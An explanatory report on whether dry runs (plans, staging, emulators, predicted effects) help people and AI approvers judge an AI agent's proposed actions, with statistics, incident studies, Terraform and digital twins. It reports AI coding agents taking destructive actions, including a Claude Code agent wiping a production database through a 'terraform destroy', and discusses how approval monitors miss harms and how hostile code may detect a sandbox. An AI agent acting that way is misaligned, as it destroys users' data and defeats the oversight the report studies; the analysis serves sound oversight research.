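# Does showing a dry run make people better or worse judges of an AI agent's actions?

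## What is a dry run, and how can one tell whether it makes people better judges?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, which are programs that let it edit files, run commands, send messages or change a database. Software called the harness carries out the model's tool calls. In many products, the harness asks the user for permission before it carries out a call. This request is called an approval prompt, and the person who answers it is the approver. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial use as of April 2026 and found approval prompts in 15 of them.

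The person approving an agent's action often sees only the command. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. In 31 of them, they traced part of the problem to approval prompts that showed a command without its effects. A command such as `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code is in the script.

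A dry run is an attempt to fill that gap. The term covers any rehearsal of a proposed action that the approver sees before the action happens, such as a written plan, a trial in a test copy or a predicted result. Microsoft's *Pattern 16A*, a design pattern for AI products, similarly recommends conveying consequences before the user acts, through a description or a simulation. It lists messages that set vague or misleading expectations as a pitfall. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that an agent that does something irreversible and then asks for approval has only notified the user.

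A database migration is a change to the structure of the tables in which an application keeps its data, such as a new column in the list of users. Migrations can be short to write but hard to reverse, because deleting a table also deletes its rows. A guide from Neon, a database hosting company, updated in September 2026, walks through a harmless example. A user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to add a column that records when each row was created. The agent first opens a temporary branch of the database, makes the change there and runs a query to check it, leaving production (the live system that real users and real data depend on) untouched. Then it reports a migration number, the name of the branch and the result, "Success", and asks whether to apply the change to the production branch. The user types "yeah do it", and the agent applies the change.

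That approval rested on one word. A copy of Neon's tool code that Glama hosts, which may lag behind the current version, explains why the report was so thin: the code instructs the agent to leave SQL statements, data types, constraints and default values out of its request for approval. The approver learns that the change ran and hears very little about what the change was. (Neon's reference page, updated in November 2026, is stricter than its own example. There Neon advises users to review every action and never to connect such agents to production databases.)

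*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more harmful migration. The user asks an agent to run `make migrate`, which performs the migration but also drops three tables. The command finishes without an error, so a bare report of success would look the same as for the harmless migration. The paper's system, Caper, first runs each command in an isolated copy and gives a short report of the observed effects to a second AI model, which decides whether to allow it. Here the report listed a database file that had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the second model refused the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

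Caper's approver is a machine, and machines now make many approval decisions in everyday products too. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Anthropic still warns against using auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations, which probably include changes to a live database. Human approvers are therefore still needed, but they answer fewer prompts and the stakes of each are higher.

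### What actually runs

Dry runs differ most in what the computer executes before the approver decides.

A written plan or list of changes describes a proposed change without running any of it. Claude Code has a plan mode in which the agent reads files, explores with commands and writes a proposal, and normally cannot edit the source until the user approves. One approval option switches the session straight into auto mode, so approving the plan can take the place of approving each later edit. Magentic-UI, an open-source research interface from Microsoft, lets the user and the agent write the plan together, which Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) call co-planning in *Magentic-UI*. A language model writes the plans in both systems, so they are statements of intent.

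Ordinary software can also produce a list of changes. Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from configuration files, has a preview command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform reads the current state of the live objects, compares it with the configuration and lists the actions that would make the two match. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the system after the preview can make the final effect differ from it, and tells users to check the final plan again before they apply it.

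The approver also has to understand what the entries in such a list refer to. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, a first-hand account by alexeyondata, describes a February 2026 migration in which a Claude Code agent wiped a course platform's production infrastructure, including two and a half years of student submissions and the automated snapshots. Recovery took about 24 hours. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424*, the deletion happened after an outdated Terraform state file, the tool's record of what exists, was restored and nobody stopped a `terraform destroy` command.

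In staging, the real code runs on a test copy of the live system. Neon's temporary branch does this for databases, and Caper does it for shell commands. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, works similarly. The agent's changes stay in a layer above the user's files, and at the end the user reads a list of additions, modifications and deletions before committing or discarding them. Because the code actually runs, a dropped table disappears from the copy, and anyone who looks can see that it is gone.

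Staging can't show everything that would happen in a real run. Caper cuts the copy off from the network because a message can't be recalled once sent, so the approver sees an attempted connection but not the reply. Caper also observes only one execution. Code that depends on the time, chance or its surroundings may behave differently on the next run, and hostile code may detect the sandbox and wait for the real run. A dry run's fidelity is how closely its result matches the real one, and only measurement on real systems can establish it.

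An emulator is software that imitates the responses of a real service or tool. The agent sends its calls as usual, but the emulator answers them, so no money moves and no email goes out. If the migration script notifies a billing service, an emulator can stand in for that service while the rest of the script runs in staging. ToolEmu, a research tool that Yangjun Ruan and colleagues published in 2024, uses a language model as the emulator. Wu and colleagues point out that the answers then reflect what the model predicts a call would do, which may differ from what the real code would have done.

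One can also have a model predict the outcome without executing anything. The predictor can be a general language model or a digital twin, which is a computer model of one particular real system, kept up to date with data from that system. Wu and colleagues had a language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, read each command and the files it referred to, then write a forecast of the effects for the approver. They compared these forecasts with effects observed in the sandbox. Their benchmark suited the comparison because each of its 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command but different code behind it. With forecasts, 3.9% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 7.8% with observed effects. But the approver blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when given forecasts, compared with 1.0% when given observed effects. When the code was a compiled program that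 the predictor could not read, the approver with forecasts blocked every harmless twin.

Finally, an agent can show several alternative futures side by side. He and Lim (2026), in *From Control to Foresight*, call this simulation-in-the-loop. In their example, the agent proposes a flight with a one-hour connection, and the display shows that this option carries a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids the risk for another 50 dollars, and that a flight to a different airport exists. For a migration, an agent could similarly show one path that changes the table now and another that copies the data across overnight. He and Lim present only a concept, with no product or experiment, and they warn that futures written by a language model may include invented details, leave out dependencies or be too optimistic.

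### Two rates, and why one is not enough

Whether an action is harmful depends on the request. Dropping three tables may be exactly what one task requires but do serious damage in another, so an approver has to judge the effects against what the user wanted. Once someone has sorted the proposals into harmful and harmless by this standard, two rates measure how well the approver did. The unsafe approval rate is the share of harmful proposals the approver accepts, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of harmless ones. A dry run makes someone a better judge if it lowers the unsafe approval rate without lowering the legitimate approval rate, or raises the legitimate approval rate without raising the unsafe one.

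The overall approval rate does not show how well people judge an agent's actions. Anthropic has reported that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a figure that Wu and colleagues repeat. If 5% of the proposals are harmful, someone who refuses every harmful proposal and about 2% of the harmless ones would approve 93% overall, but so would someone who approves every harmful proposal and refuses about 7% of the harmless ones.

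Some recent tests of oversight count both missed mistakes and needless interference as errors. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), for example, an AI supervisor watches another agent in a simulated back office and must either let it proceed or step in before each irreversible action.

The easiest way to lower the unsafe approval rate is to approve less. Someone who refuses everything has a rate of zero but isn't telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A smaller shift toward refusal is harder to spot. Suppose an approver refuses 45% of harmful migrations and 5% of harmless ones, then hears about a wiped database and grows nervous. Without reading any more closely, the approver now refuses 75% of the harmful ones and 20% of the harmless ones. The approver's ability to tell the two apart hasn't changed. Among a thousand proposals, 50 of them harmful, the extra refusals stop 15 more harmful migrations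 and turn away about 140 more harmless ones. That may be a sensible trade if one wiped database does more damage than ten needless delays.

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, quantifies that distinction. In this theory, each proposal gives the approver an impression of danger, which is stronger for proposals that look worse. The impressions from harmless and harmful proposals overlap, because a harmless migration can look alarming and a harmful one can look routine. The usual model represents the two sets of impressions as bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is $d'$ (read "d-prime"). The approver refuses any proposal whose impression of danger is above a cut-off $c$, measured from the midpoint between the centres.

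Let $H$ be the share of harmful proposals that the approver refuses and $F$ the share of harmless proposals that the approver refuses. The unsafe approval rate is then $1-H$ and the legitimate approval rate $1-F$. Write $z(p)$ for the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the curve below it, so that $z(50\%)=0$ and $z(84\%)$ is about 1. The model implies

$$z(H) = \frac{d'}{2} - c, \qquad z(F) = -\frac{d'}{2} - c.$$

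Subtracting one equation from the other isolates the distance, and adding them isolates the cut-off:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}.$$

A larger $d'$ means the approver is better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. A $d'$ of zero means the approver refuses both at the same rate. The value of $c$ is positive when the approver leans towards approving and negative when the approver leans towards refusing. For the nervous approver above, $c$ fell from about 0.9 to about 0.1, while $d'$ stayed at 1.5.

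The twin tasks from Wu and colleagues give real values of $H$ and $F$, though for AI approvers. The last two columns follow from the formulas.

| Approver | Harmful commands refused ($H$) | Harmless twins refused ($F$) | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caper, with observed effects | 84.3% | 1.0% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Caper, running inside Claude Code | 62.7% | 2.0% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, a safety classifier | 14.7% | 15.7% | 0.0 | 1.0 |
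| TS-Guard, a model that scores tool calls | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 3.9% | 3.9% | 0.0 | 1.8 |

The zeros are expected, because the benchmark hides the harm in code that these approvers never see. The approvers can therefore differ only in strictness, and they differ a good deal. Showing observed effects raised $d'$, which is what a dry run should do. The 3.3 is imprecise, because the refusal rate of 1.0% represents one harmless twin in 102. Across the 95% confidence interval for that rate alone, $d'$ could range from about 2.6 to 3.9. The formula also assumes equal bell curves for convenience, and it fails when an approver makes no errors of one type, since $z(0\%)$ and $z(100\%)$ are infinite. Anyone reporting $d'$ should also report the two rates used to calculate it.

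### Confidence, and what a clean rehearsal is worth

A yes or no leaves out how sure the approver is. Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated approver calls a hundred migrations "95% sure to be safe", about 95 of them should turn out harmless. Calibration is separate from discrimination, the ability to tell good proposals from bad. Someone who assigns every migration a 5% risk, in a setting where 5% are harmful, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. Another approver may rank the proposals in exactly the right order and still be far too sure about the ones at the top. Confidence also affects whether the approver opens the script or makes a backup first.

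Bayes' rule, the arithmetic for revising a probability in the light of evidence, can be used to calculate how sure a clean dry run should make someone that an action is harmless. The calculation requires three quantities. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of proposed actions are harmful, and that the dry run reveals the harm in 60% of these, which is its detection rate. Suppose also that 5% of harmless actions set off a false alarm, perhaps because the test copy lacks a file that production has.

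Out of 10,000 proposals, 500 are harmful. The dry run reveals the harm in 300 of these, and 200 come through clean. Of the 9,500 harmless proposals, 475 raise a false alarm and 9,025 come through clean. An approver looking at a clean result is therefore looking at one of 9,225 proposals, of which 200 are harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.40}{0.05 \times 0.40 + 0.95 \times 0.95} \approx 2.2\%.$$

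The risk has fallen from 5% to about 2.2%, which is useful but far from proof of safety. An approver who reads "Success" and feels certain is poorly calibrated, even though approving may well be the right decision. The remaining risk depends heavily on the detection rate. If the dry run revealed only 30% of harms, a clean result would leave the risk at 3.7%. If it revealed 90%, the risk would be about half a percent. Approvers rarely know the detection rate of the dry run in front of them, and a green tick doesn't show it.

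Of the 775 proposals that raise an alarm, only 300 (39%) are harmful. Most alarms are false even with this fairly good dry run, and an approver who notices this may start approving flagged proposals with little scrutiny.

### When a dry run helps and when it backfires

Bayes' rule describes how strong a clean result is as evidence, but not how the result changes the approver's behaviour. Someone who would have read the migration script line by line may not read it at all after seeing it succeed in staging. Some easing off is reasonable, since approvers find fewer harms per hour of checking when there are fewer to find. It becomes a problem when the dry run doesn't make up for the lost scrutiny. That would be overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong.

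A little algebra locates the tipping point. Let $h$ be the share of harms that the approver catches without a dry run. Once there is a dry run, a harmful proposal can go one of two ways. With probability $s$, the detection rate of the dry run, the harm shows up in the rehearsal, and the approver then notices it with probability $q$. With probability $1-s$ the rehearsal comes out clean, and the approver has to catch the harm some other way, by reading the SQL or by remembering that the billing job depends on this table. Call the chance of that $r$, the remaining scrutiny. The share of harms caught is now $sq + (1-s)r$, so the dry run improves detection only if

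$$sq + (1-s)r > h.$$

The same condition, rearranged, reads

$$s(q-h) > (1-s)(h-r).$$

On the left is the gain on harms that the dry run reveals. On the right is the loss on harms that it misses.

Suppose, again with illustrative rather than measured numbers, that an approver catches 45% of harms without a dry run ($h$) and notices 90% of the harms that a dry run shows ($q$). If the dry run reveals 30% of harms ($s$), the approver's catch rate on the other harms ($r$) can fall from 45% to $(0.45 - 0.27)/0.70$, or about 26%, before the approver catches fewer harms overall than with no dry run. If the dry run reveals 60% of harms, it helps even when $r$ is zero, because the approver still catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of all harms. The same is true whenever $s$ is above $h/q$, which is 50% here.

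The 90% figure for $q$ may be too high, because $q$ depends on what the reviewer is shown. A dry run on a database branch may contain evidence of a dropped table while the approval request contains only "Success". When Wu and colleagues kept the sandbox run but removed the line-by-line comparison of file contents from the report given to their AI approver, harmful outcomes rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. All of the increase came from tasks in which the command overwrote a file, where the report now listed only a change in size. Deleted files were as visible as before. In the example above, if $q$ is 50% instead of 90%, even a dry run with a 60% detection rate needs $r$ to stay above about 38%.

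The effect of a dry run depends on which harms it reveals as well as how many. Comparing $r$ with 45% assumes that the hidden and revealed harms were equally easy to catch without the dry run. Suppose instead that the 30% of harms it reveals are the obvious ones, and that the approver would have caught 80% of those anyway. To average 45% overall, the unaided approver must have been catching only 30% of the rest. The threshold for $r$ is still 26%, so the catch rate on hidden harms can fall by only four percentage points, rather than 19, before the approver does worse overall. A dry run helps by exposing what a careful reader would miss, such as a deletion buried in a compiled program. If it only repeats what the SQL already makes plain, even a small loss of attention to the hidden harms can make the approver a worse judge.

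All of this concerns harmful proposals, but false refusals need counting too. Suppose the approver who refuses 5% of harmless migrations when working unaided, for a $d'$ of 1.5, now sees a dry run with a 5% false alarm rate. They refuse nine in ten of the migrations that raise an alarm and approve all the others, so they now refuse 4.5% of harmless migrations. If the dry run has a detection rate of 60%, they also catch 54% of the harmful ones, and $d'$ rises to 1.8. If the detection rate is 30%, they catch only 27%, and $d'$ falls to 1.1. In that last case, the legitimate approval rate rises slightly, from 95% to 95.5%, and work flows a little faster, but the unsafe approval rate climbs from 55% to 73%.

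## How often do changes that passed staging still fail in production?

Software teams have used staging as a dry run for decades, and many keep detailed accounts of their worst failures. These accounts are good evidence of what staging misses, but they can't show how often it misses something, because teams don't file incident reports when staging works.

### What the incident studies counted

*What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2019) covers all 112 severe incidents at Microsoft's Azure cloud services from March to September 2018 that engineers had traced to a software bug. Software bugs accounted for about 40% of all incidents in the period. Faulty error handling caused 31% of the 112, for example when a component reported an error that no other code could deal with. Another 21% occurred because two components assumed different formats for the same data,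 and 13% were timing problems. In one format bug, a service used to answer a search without results with a success code and an empty list. After an update it returned a "not found" error instead, and programs that relied on the old answer broke. A test of that service alone would probably have passed, since the service did what its new code specified.

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) covers 152 severe incidents at Microsoft Teams. It includes only incidents with a complete post-mortem, the engineers' written account of what went wrong, a requirement that excluded about 35% of the candidates. According to a slide summary by Satarin (2023), bugs in code caused 27.0% of the incidents and bugs in configuration caused 12.5%, while the other 60% came from infrastructure, deployment, networks and other services that Teams depends on. Better testing was among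 the automation that would have helped in about 32% of incidents, compared with 15% for better alerts and triage. Staging might therefore have caught perhaps a third of these failures, although engineers write post-mortems already knowing what went wrong.

*Failures and Fixes* (Sillito and Kutomi, 2020) is the smallest of the older studies but the most useful for explaining why testing misses some failures. It analysed 30 incidents. Eight engineers described 15 of them in interviews, and the researchers chose the other 15 from 584 public reports. They judged that nearly all 30 were at least partly a failure of testing. Ten began with the release of new code or configuration, and eleven began when usage grew past some limit. The engineers tended to recall their most notable incidents, so these counts shouldn't be read as rates.

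All three studies describe systems from before the current generation of AI services, and newer work is scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a November 2026 review of roughly 1,800 papers, counts only 11 empirical studies of failures. Two recent studies cover AI services at Microsoft. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examines incidents between June 2020 and February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% at other cloud services. One reason is that an AI model can return a bad answer without any error, and often only a user notices. A staging test that only looks for errors would miss those answers too.

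*An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems* (Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues) covers 156 severe incidents from April to June 2025 on a platform that runs language models for customers. About 60% were failures of the software that runs the models, mostly timeouts and exhausted resources. The platform's workload grew 27% in those three months, so the load in a test that matched live conditions in April would have been too low by June.

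### The missing denominator

Calculating staging's detection rate requires knowing how many harmful changes it caught and how many it missed. Incident reports cover only the changes it missed. Suppose two companies have identical incident reports, each showing 100 incidents a year from changes that passed staging. If staging also stopped 900 harmful changes at the first company and 50 at the second, their detection rates would be 90% and 33%.

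*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Atlassian, GitHub, Azure, Google Cloud and Google Workspace, but every one describes a failure, so even a collection this large can't show how often changes fail. Percentages within such collections are shares of incidents, so they don't give a failure rate either. Deployment errors caused 13.2% of the Teams incidents, but the share of Teams deployments that went wrong could be a hundredth of that or less.

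A type of fault can be rare in incident records because staging catches it nearly every time. Liu and colleagues found few incidents caused by mistakes in configuration files, although other studies had reported them as frequent. They suggest that Microsoft's tools were removing most of these mistakes before release.

Many software teams track a change failure rate, the share of releases that later need a rollback or an urgent repair. If each of the two companies released 5,000 changes that year, both have a change failure rate of 2%. This helps an approver because it estimates the risk that remains after a change has passed every check. But the approver still can't tell from it which company's staging catches 90% of harms and which catches a third.

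Counts from each stage would separate them. Companies probably have these counts but seldom publish them. Company policy required Chen and colleagues to normalise even their number of incidents. Coursera, an online education company, is a partial exception. *Preproduction Deploys* (Carroll, Anand and Guo, 2021) reports that in one week of May 2021 its engineers installed 113 new versions of its cloud services for testing and released 97. The difference of 16 might include versions that failed their tests, but also experiments that nobody meant to release.

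A count of blocked changes would not separate real catches from false alarms, because once staging blocks a change, nobody learns whether it would have done harm in production. One way around this is to plant faults whose effects are known and count how many the checks catch. OpenAI has said it will deliberately roll out bad changes to test whether its systems detect them. Planting faults gives a true detection rate, but only for the kinds of fault planted.

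### Where staging differs from production

OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* describes a change that passed staging but failed in production because of scale. On 10 December 2024, engineers installed a new monitoring service on a staging cluster, which is a group of computers managed by one piece of control software. They saw no problems and rolled the service out to all of OpenAI's clusters the next day. The service sent requests from each machine to the control software, and each request took more work to answer in a larger cluster. In the largest clusters, thousands of machines sent these requests at once and overwhelmed the control software. OpenAI's services, including ChatGPT, were badly degraded or unavailable for over four hours. Before the release, the engineers had checked how much memory and processing power the service used, but not the load on the control software.

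Traffic also varies within a day. In one incident that Sillito and Kutomi describe, a team's new database setup looked fine until the daily peak, when it couldn't keep up.

Staging data differs from production data because the copies are out of date and usually incomplete. Coursera copies its production databases into staging every day and leaves out sensitive data. A migration that fails on one badly formed home address will finish cleanly on a copy without addresses. The amount of data matters too. Sillito and Kutomi describe a database that grew until it used up the space allotted to the keys that identify records, after which transactions failed. A small test database would not have come near that limit.

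In another of their incidents, production spread its cache, a store of recently used results, over several machines, while the test environment kept its cache on one. The code that unpacked results from other machines therefore never ran in testing. That code had a defect, and after release the system slowly got worse as more and more lookups failed.

Configuration changes can also skip tests that code changes have to pass. One organisation in the study took hours or days to release code, region by region, but could send a configuration change around the world in seconds. One such change caused a global outage of several services.

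A test of one program may leave out the other programs that depend on it. Sillito and Kutomi report a configuration change that altered the format of one job's output and broke the next job in the chain. In a migration, the equivalent would be a billing job that still reads the old column.

Error states are hard to rehearse because they combine in so many ways. One of the public reports describes an outage that required a configuration mistake, a disk failure and a process crash at nearly the same moment. In a simpler case, a network failed and came back, but some services stayed broken until engineers restarted them. The code had worked while the network stayed up, but testing hadn't covered recovery from a network failure.

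Other failures take longer to appear than the test lasts. After one release, a system began writing more log messages, until its disks filled up and it failed. Staging had run the same code, but not for long enough to reveal the problem. A system can also pass every test and later outgrow the test conditions. One team's content no longer fit in its cache, and some of it intermittently went missing. The team enlarged the cache, but the engineer who described the incident still wondered how long that would be enough.

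### A change that passed every check

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs so deep inside Windows that if it crashes, the whole computer crashes. In February 2024 it released a new template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the template defined 21 input fields, but the code meant to fill them supplied only 20.

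None of the tests revealed this. CrowdStrike's automated tests used 12 fixed cases, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never had to look up the missing value. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the template passed a stress test in staging on 5 March. CrowdStrike released a first set of detection rules based on it that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

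On 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets of rules, one of which had a real pattern in the 21st field. CrowdStrike's validator, a program that checks rules before release, passed that set because it was also built for 21 inputs. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The number of Windows machines reporting in returned to 99% of its earlier level around 29 July.

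CrowdStrike lists three grounds for releasing the July rules: the stress test in March, "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator", and the earlier successful releases. None of these involved a real pattern, rather than a wildcard, in the 21st field. The stress test used a different set of rules, and the four clean releases all used wildcards. The detection rate for this fault was zero, and more clean runs with a wildcard would not have raised it, because clean runs add evidence only if they differ in ways that could expose the fault.

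CrowdStrike has since added tests with a real pattern in each field. It also tests every new set of rules before release and sends it to customers in stages.

### What a Terraform plan contains

The command `terraform plan` produces a preview that shows the approver the exact list of actions Terraform has planned, and `terraform apply` carries them out. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents*, distinguish three descriptions of the same infrastructure: the engineers' configuration files; Terraform's state file, which covers only the objects that Terraform manages; and the cloud provider's own information, which Terraform has to request object by object.

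Suppose a Terraform configuration specifies three small servers. During an outage one night, an engineer uses the cloud provider's website to enlarge one of them and add two more. In the morning, an AI agent proposes a harmless change to a label and shows the approver a plan. The plan will include the label change, but also shrinking the enlarged server, because Terraform plans changes to match the configuration. HashiCorp notes that Terraform has reported such outside changes to the objects it manages since version 0.15.4. But the plan can't show that enlarging the server was the emergency repair, and it won't include the two extra servers because Terraform has no record of them.

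This kind of drift is common. In interviews with Yang and colleagues, people at a major cloud provider said engineers bypassed Terraform to fix outages quickly, try out settings, and turn on extra logging while looking for a fault.

A plan also has gaps for values that don't exist yet. The identifier of a new server appears as "known after apply", because the cloud provider only assigns it when the server is created. These gaps can make a plan list changes that never happen. HashiCorp describes a plan that listed two changes, but Terraform made only one. The second object depended on data that Terraform would read again during the apply step, so the plan marked it as a possible change, but the data hadn't changed. Missing permissions can also make a plan inaccurate. If Terraform has permission to create an object but not to read it, some providers report that the object doesn't exist, and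 the next plan proposes to create it again.

A plan can also go out of date before someone approves it. Terraform lets an engineer save a plan to a file and apply that exact plan later. A reply in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, explains that each new version of the state file gets a higher serial number, and a saved plan records the number of the version it started from. If the latest number is different when someone tries to apply the plan, Terraform refuses. This catches changes that a colleague made through Terraform in the meantime, but it misses changes made on the provider's website, because those don't create a new version of the state file. If nobody saved the plan, Terraform computes a new one at the apply step and asks for approval again.

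A plan also doesn't guarantee that the cloud provider will accept the changes. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem in CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. They had six language models write templates for 153 tasks. They ran static checks on each template's format and syntax, which create nothing, and then deployed the template to a real Amazon account kept for testing. Of the templates that passed the static checks, 42.7% failed on deployment. A well-formed template can still name a machine image that Amazon has withdrawn or a service that a region doesn't offer.

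Unlike the figures from incident reports, this one has a denominator, so we can roughly estimate the detection rate. On average, 24.6% of the models' first attempts deployed successfully. If the 42.7% also describes first attempts, then out of 100 templates the static checks stopped about 57 and passed 43, of which 18 failed on deployment. The checks therefore caught 57 of 75 faulty templates, or about three quarters. Templates that passed still had a 43% risk of failure because most templates were faulty to begin with. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones very likely write fewer faulty templates, which would lower that risk even if the checks stayed the same.

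Zhang and colleagues also collected existing templates from Amazon's samples and public code. Of the 465 that passed the syntax check, 200 remained after trial deployments. Some of this loss probably reflects the test account, which started out empty, rather than the templates. Common problems included missing networks and other resources that a template expected to exist already. Such a template might work in its author's own account, so a test environment that doesn't match the real one can produce false alarms as well as false reassurance.

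A successful deployment also doesn't mean that a template does what the user asked for. The researchers compared the models' final templates for 51 of the tasks with the users' requests, and only 25.2% had all the required components and settings.

### Replaying real traffic and releasing gradually

Engineers can make testing more like production through traffic replay, in which they record real requests and send them to a new version of the software before its release. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for its recommendation system. Meta records between one request in 100,000 and one in 14,800, usually from the last one to four hours. It then sends each recorded request to both the current version and the new one, so that an unusually demanding request affects both.

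No user sees the new version's replies, but it may pass calls on to other services, including live ones. This makes the rehearsal more realistic but also able to do damage. A change to Meta's ranking service contained a bug that appeared only when a request timed out at the wrong moment. Ordinary traffic rarely triggered it, so the change passed its checks. A later replay triggered it repeatedly, and workers (the running copies of the program) in the shared ranking service began to crash. In another case, a new version of the ranking software sent data of the wrong shape to a shared prediction service, whose workers then stopped serving requests until someone restarted them. A test of the ranking software alone would have missed this, because the failure happened in the other service.

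To contain such effects, Meta now sends replayed requests to separate copies of the services they call when it can. Otherwise, it either monitors the live services and stops the experiment if they deteriorate, or confines the replayed requests to a small group of workers. The separate copies of the ranking service need less than 1% of the live service's capacity. In 90 days, workers in these copies crashed or stopped abnormally more than 200,000 times without directly affecting the workers that serve users.

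Those figures are impressive for containment, but they don't give the missing detection rate. Many of the 200,000 exits were the same crash repeating in a loop. In a separate three-month period, the monitors cancelled about 5% of one ranking service's experiments. Around four fifths of these cancellations happened because workers in the prediction service were crashing, and a single disturbance there could stop several experiments that hadn't caused it. The evaluation also doesn't count the changes that passed replay and later failed in production.

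Replay is still an approximation because it preserves the content of requests, but not the full number arriving at once or how each of a person's actions leads to the next. Replayed requests can also be mistaken for real use. In one case, replaying old requests for an outdated model made it look as if the model were still in use, which delayed its removal.

Engineers can also release the change to a few real users first, which they call a canary release. Carroll and colleagues explain that at Coursera, a new version might receive 1% or 10% of the traffic for some minutes. If its errors or delays rise noticeably above those of the old version, the engineers send all traffic back to the old one. Otherwise, they increase the new version's share step by step. Fidelity is no longer a problem because the test runs in production, but any harm is real, though it reaches fewer people than a full release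 would.

A canary release also has to last long enough for delayed failures to appear. During OpenAI's outage, machines kept working on stored copies of the network addresses they needed, and those copies expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout took 29 minutes, so most of it was over before the damage was clear. OpenAI monitored the health of its services during the rollout but didn't watch the underlying clusters closely enough.

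For an approver, the main limit of gradual release is that it suits changes engineers can make in small parts and undo. They can try a new recommendation formula on 1% of users for an hour, but they usually can't drop a table that way, and reversing the release doesn't restore the deleted rows. Before a migration like that, the approver has to rely on the rehearsal, a backup and their own reading of the code.

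## How closely do digital twins and simulated tools match the real thing?

Some systems can't be copied for testing, such as a jet engine or the Google servers behind a company's Gmail. A dry run on such a system has to use a model of it, which may be a digital twin, an emulator or a language model's prediction. Researchers have measured how closely all three match the real thing, but their measures are often more useful for comparing robots or AI agents than for deciding whether to approve a single action.

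### Building and checking a digital twin

A digital twin of an aircraft engine starts as an ordinary simulation. Engineers write equations for heat, airflow and wear, and enter that particular engine's dimensions and materials. *The Digital Twin Landscape* (US National Academies, 2024) explains that a simulation becomes a digital twin when information flows both ways between the model and the real object. Measurements from the engine update the model, and the model's predictions guide decisions about the engine, such as when to service it. This loop may run continuously, as in the control of a wind farm, or once after each flight.

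An update combines what the model predicted with what a sensor measured. Suppose the model puts a temperature inside the engine at 900 degrees, give or take 20, and a sensor reads 940, give or take 10. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, the best estimate weights each number by one over its squared uncertainty:

$$\frac{900/20^2 + 940/10^2}{1/20^2 + 1/10^2} = 932.$$

The new estimate is uncertain by about 9 degrees, less than the model or the sensor alone. Engineers can also use the mismatch to correct estimates of quantities that no sensor measures directly, such as how worn a part is.

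The committee describes three checks. Verification tests whether the program solves its equations correctly. Validation measures how accurately the model represents the real system for its intended use. A program that correctly solves the wrong equations would pass verification but fail validation. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off the predictions could be, given errors in the measurements, parameters and equations.

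Engineers have to keep repeating these checks because the engine wears and people replace sensors and update the model. Validation also covers only the use it was designed for, so a twin that accurately predicts when its engine needs maintenance may not accurately predict how the engine behaves when run faster than usual.

The data that keep a twin accurate come from what the system has already done, but an approver may have to judge an action that would put the system in a condition it has never been in. The committee lists validation in such conditions as an area that needs research. It also notes that engineers can judge a twin by its average error or by its worst error. A twin with a tiny average error over a thousand routine flights could still be badly wrong about one unusual manoeuvre.

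Little evidence has been published on how well digital twins perform. In *The role of computational science in digital twins*, a commentary on a National Academies committee's report, Willcox and Segundo write that "the publicity currently outweighs the evidence base of success". According to the committee, many of the most advanced twins are custom-built for one application, and significant gaps remained before the US Department of Defense could adopt the Air Force's twin of its airframes.

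### Simulated and real robots

Robotics has better measurements, because researchers can run the same policy (the program that chooses a robot's movements) many times in a simulator and on a real robot. This gives each policy a success rate in simulation and another in reality. The Pearson correlation measures how closely these pairs of rates follow a straight line across several policies. A correlation of 1 means they lie exactly on a rising line, and 0 means no linear relationship.

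Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, scanned a laboratory in 3D and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. They ran nine navigation models in the scan and on a wheeled robot in the real laboratory. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 steps. With the settings of a 2019 competition, the correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18. On a score that also rewarded short routes, the correlation was 0.603, and Habitat ranked 9 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order.

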